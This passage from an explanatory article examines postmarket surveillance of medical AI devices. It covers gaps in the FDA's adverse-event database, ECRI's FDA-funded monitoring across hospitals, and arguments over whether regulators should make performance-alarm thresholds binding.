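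In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to run a surveillance system and report serious incidents, but they don't set a performance threshold for individual hospitals either. Harvey writes in *Sharp focus* (2026) that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use, and that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring. In October 2026, UK and US officials were still discussing suitable frameworks for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026).

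### A database with no place for gradual decline

Without routine testing, regulators depend on reports of harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such reporting works for AI devices in the FDA's main database of medical device problems. The study linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

Most of the reports concerned a few products. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 and a blood-glucose monitor for 275. The researchers wrote that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four largest product groups account for 82%. By either figure, hundreds of devices had few reports or none. Those devices may work well, or people may not have noticed or reported their errors. The database doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, so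 nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

The reports also lack the information needed to find a hospital where faults are occurring. All 943 omitted the location of the event, and 32% omitted the date. Even if ten hospitals with the same scanner had reported the same fault, the database would not have shown what they had in common.

Better forms would not completely solve the problem, because the FDA designed the system for events that happen to one patient. Babic and colleagues describe a model that gives each of 100 patients an 80% probability of disease when only 30 of them are sick. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since a patient with an 80% probability of disease may still be healthy, so the fault is visible only across the group. There is also no way to report a change in the patients, or in the link between their features and the disease, because such a change is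 not an adverse event.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months if they have substantially changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. Manufacturers would also check performance in different patient groups. This would at least give them a place to record gradual decline. But the hospital in the example sees about 18,000 patients in three months, so quarterly reports are more useful for comparing hospitals than for protecting patients at any one of them. Babic and colleagues also acknowledge that the patient population can change without the manufacturer's knowledge, which is the change a batch test looks for.

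### The FDA pays for a view across hospitals

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit organisation that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from the devices they use, and publish the results on public dashboards. It will also test some devices in its laboratory. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to AI and has begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management.

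The project could apply the same measure to the same device at many sites, which neither a single hospital nor the FDA's database can do. Its usefulness will depend on whether the dashboards show each site separately and how ECRI chooses the hospitals, neither of which the announcement specifies. An average across sites could hide the one hospital in twenty where a device fails. Hospitals that volunteer for a study of AI performance probably have better equipment and more staff to check results than most, so finding no failures at 59 volunteers would be weaker evidence than finding none at 59 hospitals drawn at random.

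The announcement mentions no alarm thresholds. It also doesn't say whether hospitals will confirm diagnoses in unflagged patients. Without those diagnoses, ECRI could measure how often a device flags patients but not how many cases it misses.

### Should thresholds be binding?

Manufacturers that set their own alarm thresholds have a reason to make them lenient. A strict monitor produces more alarms, investigations and reports, which makes the product look worse than a competitor's that nobody monitors closely. Babic and colleagues raise the possibility that the manufacturers of the two products with the most reports were simply more diligent. A common threshold would remove the advantage of lax monitoring. It would also help small hospitals, which lack the statisticians to judge a vendor's choice and the bargaining power to change it.

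A badly chosen threshold can also make a monitor useless without anyone noticing, as the preset limit in AEGIS would have done with batches of 100 patients. A regulator that required a detection rate for a stated batch size would have exposed this before the monitor went into use.

However, Coleman (2025) argues in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that hospitals will not adopt monitoring that costs too much or burdens their staff. Coleman would limit AI-specific surveillance to devices that both have unpredictable outputs and could seriously harm patients through errors, and leave the rest to the ordinary safety rules. If an expert takes five minutes to confirm each diagnosis, the 14,600 diagnoses needed for the guarantee above would take about 1,200 hours a year, which is most of a full-time job at one hospital.

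A single legal threshold would also suit some models badly, because losing five points of sensitivity matters more in a model that looks for bleeding in the brain than in one that measures bone age. A small clinic might never collect enough cases to show that it meets the threshold, and if the model then had to be switched off, rural patients and small minorities would lose it first. A drift score is an even worse basis for a legal limit, since it depends on the batch size and the features as well as on the shift.

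These objections are stronger against a single number for all devices than against binding rules. A regulator could require every manufacturer of a high-risk diagnostic model to fill in the five clauses, justify the numbers, and publish the results for each site. Authorised change control plans in the US already work in a similar way, since the manufacturer proposes the criteria and must then keep to them. The regulator could set a minimum detection rate only where a missed diagnosis can kill or disable. To keep costs down, it could let small hospitals pool their diagnoses by scanner model, provided the manufacturer states its assumption that the scanners perform alike.
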